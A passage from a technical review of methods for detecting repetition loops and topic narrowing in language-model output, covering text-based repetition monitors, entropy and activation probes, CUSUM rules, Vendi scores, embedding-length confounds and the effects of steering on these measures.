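| Count of the latest n-gram | text | 14% (+187) | 30%* (+156) | 7% (+156) |
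| Average entropy | confidence | 11% (+536) | 12%* (+964) | 8% (+496) |
| Average −ln p | confidence | 13% (+400) | 10% (+945) | 5% (+347) |
| Frozen probe | activations | 66% (−172) | 59% (−137) | 26% (+108) |
| Adapted probe, same layer | activations | 70% (−214) | 66% (−236) | 31% (+76) |

\* Raised an alarm on fewer than 90% of the loops.

Random alarms, which flag every token with the same small probability, are the baseline for judging the monitors. On Apertus, 25% of them come before the loop begins, because roughly a quarter of a looping response precedes the loop. The length rule always raises its alarm at token 4,096, so its delays show where loops begin. The median onset was token 820 on Apertus, 1,138 on Llama and 408 on Mistral, so a monitor has the least time to react on Mistral.

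### Monitors that read the text

The simplest monitors measure repetition in a sliding window of the most recent tokens. One measure is the share of repeated n-grams, which is seq-rep-n computed on the window instead of the whole text. Another is the type-token ratio, also called distinct-1. A third is the compression ratio, which is the size of the text after lossless compression divided by its original size. A compressor replaces a repeated passage with a short reference to the earlier copy, so looping text has a very low ratio.

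Short windows react quickly, but a normal table or list can fill one with repeated tokens. Avoiding false alarms on such text requires a threshold so high that the monitor also misses real loops. With false alarms limited to 1%, a monitor tracking the share of repeated four-token sequences flagged only 12% of the looping tokens on Apertus with a 32-token window, and 81% with a 1,024-token window.

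PREWARN's selection procedure therefore chose windows of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens for the two monitors that measure a share. With windows that long, the score mostly reflects how repetitive the response has been so far. Some of the early alarms probably came from responses that had been repetitive from the start, and the overall share of early alarms was only slightly above chance.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, combine several cheap signals into a detector. It computes them over the last 256 tokens and takes a vote among three conditions:

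- the type-token ratio is below 0.2;
- the compression ratio is below 0.12;
- the most likely next token has had a probability above 0.9 for at least six steps in a row.

The detector raises an alarm only if at least two conditions hold. It also needs evidence that the repetition is persistent: either almost nothing new has appeared for four consecutive steps, or the end of the text keeps matching the passage just before it. It cannot raise an alarm in the first 64 tokens, or in the 32 tokens after the program has intervened.

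A type-token ratio below 0.2 allows at most 51 distinct tokens in a window of 256. If 60% of the tokens in healthy text are distinct and a loop repeats a phrase of 20 distinct tokens, the window falls to 51 distinct tokens only when about 205 of its 256 tokens belong to the loop. By then the model has written the phrase ten times. If the model instead repeats a paragraph with 60 distinct tokens, the ratio settles at 0.23 and never meets the threshold, so the other two conditions both have to hold.

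When LoopGuard raises an alarm, it deletes the model's stored vectors for the repeated passage but keeps those for the first 32 tokens and a small sample of the rest. On prompts designed to cause loops, this reduced the share of looping texts from 94–100% to 1–3% for two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. A typical text needed three to five interventions, and most interventions happened between tokens 800 and 1,300.

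With the confidence condition alone, 35.4% of texts still looped and 21.2% of interventions came too early, before clear repetition. The full detector, which adds the vote, reduced these figures to 1.3% and 1.7%. Removing stored vectors continually, without a detector, left 79.8% of texts looping.

These results probably overstate how well LoopGuard works, because Xu and colleagues counted a text as looping only if it had at least 2,480 tokens and its type-token ratio and compression ratio were below the same two thresholds that help trigger the intervention. A program that keeps a text just above the thresholds, or ends it before 2,480 tokens, therefore counts as preventing a loop even if the text is poor. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may miss text that repeats its meaning in different words. They also report slightly better scores on a question-answering test with LoopGuard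 than without it, but the answers are short, so the test doesn't measure false alarms in long texts.

### Monitors that read the model's confidence

Entropy and perplexity are candidate monitors because a loop is highly predictable, but they fall only from the second occurrence of a phrase onwards, once the model can copy it. The first occurrence is new text, and both measures are about as high there as anywhere else.

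Averaging adds to the delay. Suppose entropy is 0.5 nats in ordinary text and 0.05 nats once a 40-token sentence starts to recur. A monitor that averages over 256 tokens and has an alarm threshold of 0.2 nats would raise the alarm about 210 tokens after the onset. The first copy of the sentence takes up 40 of those tokens, and the average then takes about 170 more to fall below the threshold. The actual delays in PREWARN were longer, with medians of roughly 500 to 960 tokens for entropy.

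*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same timing in reasoning models. In the plotted examples, entropy dropped towards zero only when the loop began. Just before a model repeated whole statements, its text contained unusually many words such as "But" and "Wait", where the model is typically uncertain how to continue. Low entropy may therefore be the wrong signal to look for just before such a loop. This could help explain why entropy monitors did worse than random alarms, although PREWARN tested other models.

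Confident passages are also common in healthy text. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, had Pythia, an older model with 6.9 billion parameters, continue quotations from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects. They collected 4,701 runs of six tokens in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9, nearly the same as LoopGuard's confidence condition. About 41% of these runs appeared word for word in the training data, including standard phrases such as licence terms. The others had no exact match, but even the least natural examples were coherent. About 21% of all the runs repeated part of the prompt. Technical terms and memorised sentences can therefore trigger a confidence monitor, so its threshold has to be strict enough to let them pass.

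Correlation dimension uses the same probabilities differently. It is the measure that Du and Tanaka-Ishii used to define collapse in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*. At each step, the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens form a vector, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Let C(ε) be the share of all pairs of points that are closer together than a distance ε. The correlation dimension is the number d for which

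C(ε) ∝ ε^d

holds at small distances. In practice, a program estimates it as the slope of ln C(ε) against ln ε.

Halving ε halves the number of close pairs if the points are spread along a line, so d = 1, and leaves a quarter of them if the points are spread over a surface, so d = 2. Healthy text has a much higher dimension, and Du and Tanaka-Ishii took a value above 8 to mean that a text had not collapsed. In a perfect ten-token loop, the model keeps returning to the same ten points. Many pairs are then almost no distance apart, so a smaller ε doesn't exclude them and the slope approaches zero.

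Du and Tanaka-Ishii compare three measures on one text. Entropy fluctuated well before the loop, so it gave no clear signal. Distinct-2 fell only after the repetition had become explicit. The correlation dimension was stable during normal writing and dropped sharply as the text collapsed. It also fell when they held entropy constant at 2.0 nats, a condition in which an entropy monitor would detect no change.

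This is promising for detecting the milder collapse in which phrases recur with small changes. But a comparison on a single text can't establish how often the measure would raise false alarms, and Du and Tanaka-Ishii did not check whether the drop came before or after an annotated onset. The monitor also has to compare each new point with all the earlier ones, so it takes more computation as the text grows.

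### Probes on the model's activations

A linear probe reads the activation at one layer, computes a weighted sum of its values and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. De Negri and colleagues trained their probes to give a high score starting 256 tokens before the onset of the loop. A frozen probe does not change the model and uses activations that the model already computes, so running it adds almost no computation.

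Frozen probes raised an alarm on at least 99% of the loops in all three models. The first alarm came before the loop began in 66% of these cases on Apertus, 59% on Llama and 26% on Mistral. The median alarm came 172 tokens before the loop began on Apertus and 137 tokens before on Llama, but 108 tokens after on Mistral.

On Apertus and Llama, the alarms seem to respond to an approaching loop. The Apertus probe flagged 19% of the last 256 tokens before the onset, compared with 6% of earlier tokens. For Llama, the figures were 9% and 3%. For Mistral, they were 3% and 5%, so the probe gave no warning before the loop began. Mistral may have little advance signal to detect, or a linear probe may be unable to detect it.

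The probes' success on Apertus and Llama may be partly due to response length. Most healthy responses from these models had ended by the point where loops typically began, and the probes also flagged more tokens in healthy responses as those grew longer. De Negri and colleagues did not include a baseline that raises an alarm once a response outlasts 95% of healthy ones, so it is unclear how much a probe adds to a simple token count.

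An adapted probe works on a second, slightly retrained copy of the model's layers, which has to be run separately at every token. On Apertus, at the same layer, the adaptation raised the proportion of the last 256 tokens before the onset that were flagged from 19% to 52%. However, the share of loops with an early first alarm rose only from 66% to 70%, because most of the additional flags were in responses that already had one. Many of them were also more than a thousand tokens before the onset.

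AUROC was a poor guide to choosing a probe. It stayed above 0.96 at every layer of Apertus, but the share of tokens flagged just before repetition began was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst.

### Stricter budgets and unfamiliar prompts

The frozen probes' performance depends strongly on the false-alarm budget. The last row of the table shows their results on programming contests and medical questions, two sources of prompts that De Negri and colleagues kept out of training and calibration. Results for random alarms are in brackets.

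| Prompts and budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources, 1% | 43% (22%) | 18% (32%) | 8% (15%) |
| Familiar sources, 5% | 66% (25%) | 59% (34%) | 26% (17%) |
| Familiar sources, 10% | 75% (28%) | 72% (37%) | 38% (20%) |
| Unseen sources, 5% | 46% (22%) | 20% (14%) | 12% (20%) |

With a budget of 1%, the probes on Llama and Mistral warned less often than chance, although they detected most loops. On the unseen sources, the median alarm came after the loop began for all three models.

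The figures for unseen sources are close to those for familiar sources with a 1% false-alarm budget. One likely reason is that thresholds set to give 5% false alarms gave only about 0.3% on the new prompts. Lowering the thresholds until false alarms reached 5% might recover some of the lost warnings. On Llama, the loops also began much sooner, at a median of token 334 instead of 1,138, which left less time for a warning.

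Adapted probes performed better, but unevenly. On Apertus, they warned before almost all of the loops, though there were only 24. On Llama, one of them warned before 53% of the loops on average, but the figure was 95% on programming and 2% on medical questions. On Mistral, the results varied so much between training runs that the average means little.

The lead times depend on how the start of a loop is defined, and a later starting point would make every alarm look earlier. De Negri and colleagues counted loops that ended before the limit as healthy, so alarms on them counted as false, which somewhat inflates the false-alarm rates. They also did not test separately whether the probes confuse a loop with repetition that the user asked for.

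### Accumulating evidence sentence by sentence

Duan and colleagues combined a classifier with a rule that accumulates evidence. They tested reasoning models on 700 problems chosen to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Their monitor covers only loops of whole statements, because repeated digits are often a legitimate part of a calculation.

For each sentence i, the monitor averages the activations in the last layer and computes a linear score xᵢ, which is positive when the model seems to be in a loop. It then updates a running total,

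Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r),

where r is the average score in healthy text. It raises an alarm when S stays above a threshold h for p sentences in a row. This is the cumulative-sum rule (CUSUM), which statisticians use to find the point at which a process changes.

Here is an invented run with r = −1, h = 4 and p = 2:

| Sentence | Score x | x − r | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
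| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

Sentence 2 scores high but causes no alarm because the total stays below 4 and then falls. From sentence 4 on, every score is above the healthy average, and the total passes the threshold at sentence 6. The alarm comes at sentence 7, when the total has been above the threshold for two sentences in a row.

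On eight models, the rule raised an alarm before the repetition began in 64% to 76% of looping texts, on average 1,300 to 1,870 tokens ahead. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of healthy texts. Removing the requirement of several sentences in a row increased early detection to 72% to 86%, but increased false alarms to 40% to 62%.

The choice of r may contribute to the false alarms. If r is exactly the healthy average, healthy text pushes the total up about as often as down. Since the total can't fall below zero, a long enough healthy text eventually crosses any threshold. Setting r halfway between the averages for healthy and looping text is more common and would prevent this drift, but the monitor would respond more slowly.

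This rule's 74% is higher than the 66% for the probes in PREWARN, but the rule had about five times as many false alarms and the test conditions differed, so the figures don't show that it is better. Duan and colleagues used greedy decoding, prompts that provoke loops, and equal numbers of looping and non-looping texts, whereas the loops in PREWARN arose under ordinary sampling and were rare. The studies also defined the start of a loop differently. De Negri and colleagues counted from the first copy of the phrase, while Duan and colleagues used a rule that identifies the start of the repetition. If that rule places the start one copy later, a repeated phrase of 200 tokens adds 200 tokens to the lead.

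The long lead times may still reflect something real. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by their activations and found that a model often began to cycle through the same groups while its wording was still changing. A warning well before the first verbatim copy is therefore plausible in reasoning models, where the text keeps returning to an unsolved problem before it repeats itself word for word.

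### Monitoring a steered model

The loops in all of these experiments arose without steering toward a topic or concept. Steering can shift a monitor's scores even when the text is healthy, so a threshold set on an unsteered model may be wrong for a steered one.

Activation steering adds λs, a multiple of the steering vector s, to the activation. If the probe reads that activation directly, its weighted sum changes by λ times the dot product of s and the probe's weights, whether the text is healthy or looping. Suppose the highest scores of healthy responses follow a normal distribution and the threshold allows 5% of them to raise an alarm. If steering raises all scores by one standard deviation, false alarms increase to 26%. If it lowers them by the same amount, false alarms fall to 0.4%, but many correct warnings disappear too. The probes in PREWARN also rescale the activation first, so a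 very long steering vector would shrink the part that signals a loop.

A bonus on token scores affects the activations only by changing the text. A text full of words about the sea is like a new source of prompts, and the frozen probes did poorly on prompts from new sources.

Steering can set off an entropy monitor before anything has repeated. In the earlier example with five words about the sea, steering at λ = 20 lowers the entropy from 1.4 nats to 0.2 at the first word, so a monitor that uses the steered probabilities would raise an alarm immediately. Using the model's own probabilities, before the program adds the bonus, avoids this, but the monitor would still react late.

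A designer can recalibrate a monitor by generating healthy texts at the steering strength the system will use, then using them to set the threshold. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, a sample of 100 healthy texts typically contains between 3 and 7 false alarms, which is too imprecise for enforcing a strict limit on false alarms. A sample of 1,000 typically contains between 43 and 57. Checking whether the alarms are early takes more work, because someone has to mark where the loop begins in each looping text.

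### What an alarm should trigger

How to respond to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be correct. In 1,000 responses from Apertus, about 32 loop, and the frozen probe warns before 21 of those loops. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 48 of the 968 healthy responses, so more than two thirds of these alarms are false. For Llama, there are about 46 early warnings and 46 false alarms. Discarding the text at every alarm would therefore lose a lot of healthy text.

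If a steered model loops in half of its texts and a recalibrated probe performs as well as it did on Apertus, the probe would give about 13 correct warnings for every false alarm. A much stronger response to each warning can therefore be justified in a system that loops often, because the warning is more likely to be correct.

When a monitor warns before a loop begins, the most sensible response in a steered system is probably to reduce λ temporarily. If the warning is correct, this removes one likely cause of the loop before there is any repeated text for the model to copy, while a false alarm only makes the text follow the topic less closely for a few sentences.

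Once a loop is running, lowering λ may not be enough, because the copies already in the text make further copies more likely. The program should also delete the repeated passage and continue from before the loop began, with weaker steering or a higher temperature. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie et al., 2025, cited in De Negri et al.) does something similar. It cuts off a reasoning model's text when it detects a loop and lets the model write again from there.

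Late detection is often good enough if the aim is to save computation. On Apertus, a monitor that tracks the share of recently used tokens detected every loop, with a median delay of 230 tokens, while the median loop would otherwise have run for more than 3,000 tokens. This monitor needs neither training nor access to the model's activations. An early warning is more useful when users read the text as the model writes it, because the program can't take back repetition they have already seen. But De Negri and colleagues have not yet tested whether acting on a warning prevents the loop.

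## Detecting topic narrowing when no words repeat

Most of the monitors above detect repeated tokens or the high confidence that comes with copying. A text can stay on one small subject without either. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence over 50 rounds, each time starting from the previous output. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B soon alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". Side by side, these two sentences contain no repeated run of four words, so seq-rep-4 is 0. The earlier list of drinks also scored 0, and a text could keep that score indefinitely if every sentence were a new paraphrase.

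The size of the text unit being compared also matters. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased whole paragraphs, exact copies of a paragraph were uncommon, but individual sentences often recurred.

### One text or many answers

Narrowing can occur within one text, when its sentences keep making the same point, or across many answers to one prompt, when each answer is varied within itself but they all resemble each other.

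Names in fiction are an easy case to measure, because a program can count them without embeddings. For Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, 20 models wrote 44,782 stories. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N characters, the probability that two characters drawn at random share a name is

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

With ordinary prompts this averaged 7.3%, about what 14 equally common names would give. Each story might still read well. When the researchers told the models to avoid a list of overused names, other names took their place, so a monitor that counted only the listed names would have wrongly indicated that the problem was fixed.

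The 25 metrics in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) distinguish content shared between answers, such as overlapping words, from properties of each answer, such as vocabulary richness. Ten richly worded stories about the same lighthouse would score well on vocabulary but badly on shared content.

### Pairwise similarity and the Vendi score

Two common measures work at both levels. The items can be the sentences of one text or the complete answers to one prompt. Let x₁, …, xₙ be their embeddings, scaled to length one. The mean pairwise cosine similarity is

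H = (1/(n(n − 1))) · Σ xᵢ · xⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j.

A higher H means a narrower set. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that counts distinct items instead. The program puts all the cosines xᵢ · xⱼ into an n × n table, including the ones on the diagonal, and divides every entry by n. It then computes the eigenvalues κ₁, …, κₙ of this matrix, which describe how the items spread over n perpendicular directions. They are never negative and add up to one, so they have an entropy, just like token probabilities. The Vendi score is the exponential of that entropy:

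VS = exp(−Σ κᵢ ln κᵢ).

It equals 1 when all the items are identical and n when they are all at right angles.

If every pair among four sentences has a cosine of 0.75, one eigenvalue is (1 + 3 × 0.75)/4 = 0.8125 and the other three are each (1 − 0.75)/4 = 0.0625. The entropy is 0.169 + 0.520 = 0.689, and its exponential is 1.99, so the four sentences count as about two distinct ones.

Mean cosine and the Vendi score can give different results. A text that makes two unrelated statements twice each has a mean cosine of 0.33 and a Vendi score of 2. Four different sentences with a cosine of 0.33 between every pair have the same mean but a Vendi score of 3.5. Friedman and Dieng found that one molecule-generating program was among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but ranked last by Vendi score, because it produced many exact duplicates. The Vendi score is the better choice for a text that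 alternates between a few statements.

Neither measure reflects quality. As Friedman and Dieng point out, random noise gets a high diversity score, so a designer also needs to measure quality.

### Length changes the scores

The Vendi score depends on the number of items, even if their similarity stays the same. With a cosine similarity of 0.75 between every pair, four sentences score 2.0, ten score 2.8 and a hundred score 5.5. A monitor that scored the whole text so far would therefore show diversity rising as the text grew, even if the text became no more varied. Scoring a fixed number of recent sentences avoids this.

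Longer items can also look more alike. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With DeBERTa, which had no training in judging sentence similarity, the mean pairwise cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, which has such training, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. A third model, mpnet, showed no clear trend, staying between 0.125 and 0.151.

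This effect had produced a false finding in Liu's earlier study, which reported that conservative commenters had become more alike after late 2022. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals remained. The replacements shared only their length with the originals, so length alone could account for most of the difference.

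Embedding similarity can vary with text length, but the effect probably differs between embedding models, so a designer has to check the one in use. Liu and Shu found that a comment's similarity to the average of all comments had a correlation of 0.52 with the logarithm of its length under DeBERTa, and 0.60 under BGE. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) compares each component of an embedding with text length over 4,410 examples and concludes instead that no correlation is strong enough to change cosine similarity much. But the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2, whereas chance would give only 0.015 if the examples were independent, and many weak correlations can add up.

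Measures based on word counts also depend on text length. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) notes that the share of repeated words grows as a text gets longer. Adding sentences therefore lowers distinct-1 but can raise the Vendi score. Comparisons between steered and unsteered texts should match both the number of sentences and sentence length.

### When the monitor uses the proxy's embeddings

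If the monitor measures spread in the same embedding space that the proxy uses, successful steering reduces the spread automatically. Suppose the sentences have an average cosine of a to the target. Their own centroid must then have a length of at least a. The squared length of that centroid is 1/n + (1 − 1/n) · H, so

H ≥ (n · a² − 1)/(n − 1).

The largest eigenvalue must also be at least a², which limits the Vendi score. For ten sentences, this gives:

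| Average similarity to the target | Lowest possible H | Highest possible Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 9.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 4.2 |

A designer who steers from 0.4 to 0.8 chooses most of this loss of variety. The Vendi score has to fall below 4.2 even if all ten sentences are excellent and make different points about the topic. An alarm set at a score of 5, for example, would go off whenever the steering worked.

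One remedy is to measure spread with a second embedding model. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) uses two, along with n-gram counts, and specifies all its measures in advance so that the researchers can't pick the most favourable one afterwards. But a second model is trained on much the same kind of text, so texts that are close together in one embedding space will usually be close together in the other. Judging translations by a metric related to the one used to select them has a similar problem.

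Another option is to remove the target direction from every embedding and measure the spread of what is left. Liu and Shu did something similar to separate a shared topic from a shared way of writing about it. Reddit comments became more alike in the weeks of major political events, but the increase in similarity disappeared once Liu and Shu removed each week's main direction. They present this as a demonstration of the problem, not a solution.

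The program must not rescale the vectors to length one after removing the direction, because this exaggerates small differences. Two steered sentences at (0.98, 0.2) and (0.98, −0.2) have a cosine of 0.92. Without the first coordinate they are 0.2 and −0.2, and rescaling turns these into 1 and −1, which are as far apart as two vectors of length one can be. Liu and Shu saw a comparable reversal in real data. People who had received an idea from an AI wrote stories that were more alike than those written without help, but subtracting the overall mean and rescaling made the AI-assisted stories look more diverse under all three embedding models.

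Topic labels don't rely on distances. A person or a model assigns each sentence to a category, and the program counts the categories. *Large Language Models as Innovators* (Bystroński, Hołysz and colleagues, 2025) scored sets of ideas in roughly this way. Its method created new ideas from points about halfway between the embeddings of two existing ones, and added the most original to the set. After one round, GPT-4o's score for the range of categories fell slightly in three of four tests. Adding ideas can't reduce a true count of categories, so the drops may be noise in GPT-4o's judgements. Labels are also coarse, so five sentences about brewing espresso get the same label whether they contain five pieces of advice or one.

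People can count the separate ideas in a text, and this count is the closest measure of what a reader cares about. Counting by hand is too slow for a monitor, but comparing automatic measures with these counts can show which one to trust.

Comparing steered texts with unsteered texts of the same prompt and length removes several distortions, because those distortions affect both sets. The best baseline would probably come from a prompt that names the topic. For example, comparing steered text about coffee with unsteered text from a prompt asking for coffee as the topic shows how much more steering narrows the text than a request does.

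### The Semantic Repulsion Technique

*Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) introduced the Semantic Repulsion Technique for people who don't want their AI-assisted writing to resemble everyone else's. The program draws 12 answers to a prompt from Qwen2.5-7B and treats the centroid of their embeddings as the consensus. It then generates an answer that should lie further from that centroid.

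The program steers generation by adjusting the larger model's logits, without using the centroid. It subtracts λ times the logits of a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the assumption that tokens to which both models assign high probability are conventional. It also lowers the logits of tokens from phrases that recur in the 12 answers or appear on a list of clichés. To keep the text fluent, it excludes tokens to which the larger model assigns very low probability and blocks repeated n-grams.

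At λ = 1.2, the answers were 85% to 167% further from the centroid than ordinary samples, depending on the type of task, and contained 43% to 95% fewer consensus phrases. The table gives the results for creative writing at several strengths. Relevance is the cosine between the answer and the prompt, and diversity is one minus the mean cosine between answers to the same prompt.

| λ | Distance from the centroid | Diversity | Relevance | Perplexity |
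|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 6.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 20.9 |
| 1.2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 73.2 |
| 1.8 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 118.2 |
| 2.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 150.9 |

Beyond λ = 1.2, the answers became more alike again while staying far from the original consensus, so they may have been converging on a new one. The evidence is thin: it comes from ten prompts with five answers each, and in brainstorming tasks the answers did not become more alike at the highest strength.

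Without the fluency controls or the phrase penalties, distance from the centroid in creative writing rose to 0.93, the highest of any version, but perplexity was above 120,000 and relevance was 0.04. Nonsensical text is very far from any centroid, so distance is as easy to over-optimise as closeness.

Sixteen people compared answers without knowing which system had produced them. They rated the answers at λ = 1.2 as more coherent than ordinary samples (3.92 against 3.48 out of 5) and more useful (3.60 against 3.10). The increase in perplexity therefore overstated the damage, which makes sense because the method is designed to choose words to which the model assigns lower probability. Originality ratings also rose, from 2.85 to 3.40, but this difference could be due to chance. Each person saw only one answer per system and task, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed more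 variety across many answers.

Khan and Wester used the same embedding model to find the centroid and to score distance, diversity and relevance. The problem described above is less serious here because the steering acts on logits and phrases, not embeddings. They acknowledge that their scores can't distinguish new ideas from new wording, and recommend that experts count the ideas.

### Crowding in the next-token distribution

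All the measures so far need several finished sentences, so they have little data early in a text. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also notes that the embeddings of partial answers are close together at first, regardless of how the answers continue. A measure computed before each token is generated would avoid this delay.

Yang, Dong and Sui (2026), in *Decoding in Geometry*, propose one. Embedding-space crowding measures how far the probability at one step falls on tokens with similar embeddings:

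crowding = Σ pᵢ · pⱼ · |cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)|, summed over all i ≠ j,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and eᵢ is its embedding. Four invented distributions show how it behaves:

| Next-token distribution | Cosine between tokens | Crowding |
|---|---|---|
| four tokens at 0.25 each | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| four tokens at 0.25 each | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| two tokens at 0.5 each | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| one token at 0.98, another at 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.03 |

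The first two distributions would have the same entropy, so crowding adds information about meaning. Among 960 solutions to competition problems by Qwen3-0.6B, 34% of the least crowded third were correct, compared with only 1.6% of the most crowded third. Crowding predicted errors better than entropy did. But these solutions cover only 30 problems, and hard problems could cause both more crowding and more errors. When Yang and colleagues reduced the probability of crowded tokens in the larger Qwen3-1.7B, its accuracy on the same competition rose only from 35.9% to 36.5%.

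Nobody has tested whether crowding rises before a text narrows, and there are reasons to doubt that crowding at a single step would reliably warn of it. Crowding is also high in healthy text when the choice is between words like "big", "large" and "huge". It drops when one token has nearly all the probability, because crowding can't exceed the chance that two draws differ. In the earlier example about the sea, that chance is 0.78 at λ = 2 and 0.09 at λ = 20, so crowding would be lowest where the text is worst. A text can also keep returning to one idea even when each step offers a varied choice, as in Du and Tanaka-Ishii's experiments at constant entropy.

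A further problem is that centroid steering can raise crowding from the first word, because the bonus favours tokens near the target, which are often near each other. As with entropy, a monitor should therefore use the model's own probabilities. Averaging crowding over a few hundred tokens and comparing it with unsteered text might then show the model's predictions becoming narrower, but averaging would bring back some of the delay.

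### Narrow text that the user wanted

A narrow text can be what someone asked for. "Espresso, latte, tea, mocha" answers a request for café drinks well, though it is a poor reply to a question about going for coffee. An instruction manual should stay on one machine, and twenty explanations of the same theorem should resemble each other. In Khan and Wester's tests, ordinary answers to technical prompts were much more alike than answers to creative ones (a diversity of 0.10 versus 0.40), and one participant did not think creativity mattered for a technical topic. Only 3 of the 16 participants would have set the divergence control to its maximum.

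A fixed limit on similarity would raise false alarms on technical prompts and miss narrowing in stories. The limit has to depend on the prompt, and people who judge whether a text is too narrow need to see the prompt too.

### A test for early warning

Topic narrowing has no agreed onset. PREWARN could count early alarms because every loop has a first token, but no token marks where a text about coffee becomes too focused on coffee. Early-warning rates for narrowing therefore can't be computed yet, and a claim that a measure detects narrowing "early" has no definite meaning.

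An experiment could supply the missing reference point. Researchers would generate texts of equal length from the same prompts while raising λ in small steps from zero. Raters who didn't know λ would see each prompt and text, count the separate ideas and rate whether their range suited the prompt. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, reliably detecting a drop of 0.3 points takes about 175 texts at each value of λ. For each automatic measure, the researchers would set a threshold that 5% of unsteered texts cross, then record the lowest λ at which clearly more than 5% of texts cross it. Without equal false-alarm rates, the most sensitive measure would appear to detect narrowing first only because it also flags normal text.

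This would show which measure responds to the weakest steering, but not which one responds earliest in a text. Testing that would also require raters to mark the sentence after which a text adds nothing new. Researchers could treat the median mark as the onset of narrowing and count how many alarms come before it. If raters of the same text typically disagreed by ten sentences, an alarm three sentences before the median would be weak evidence of early detection.
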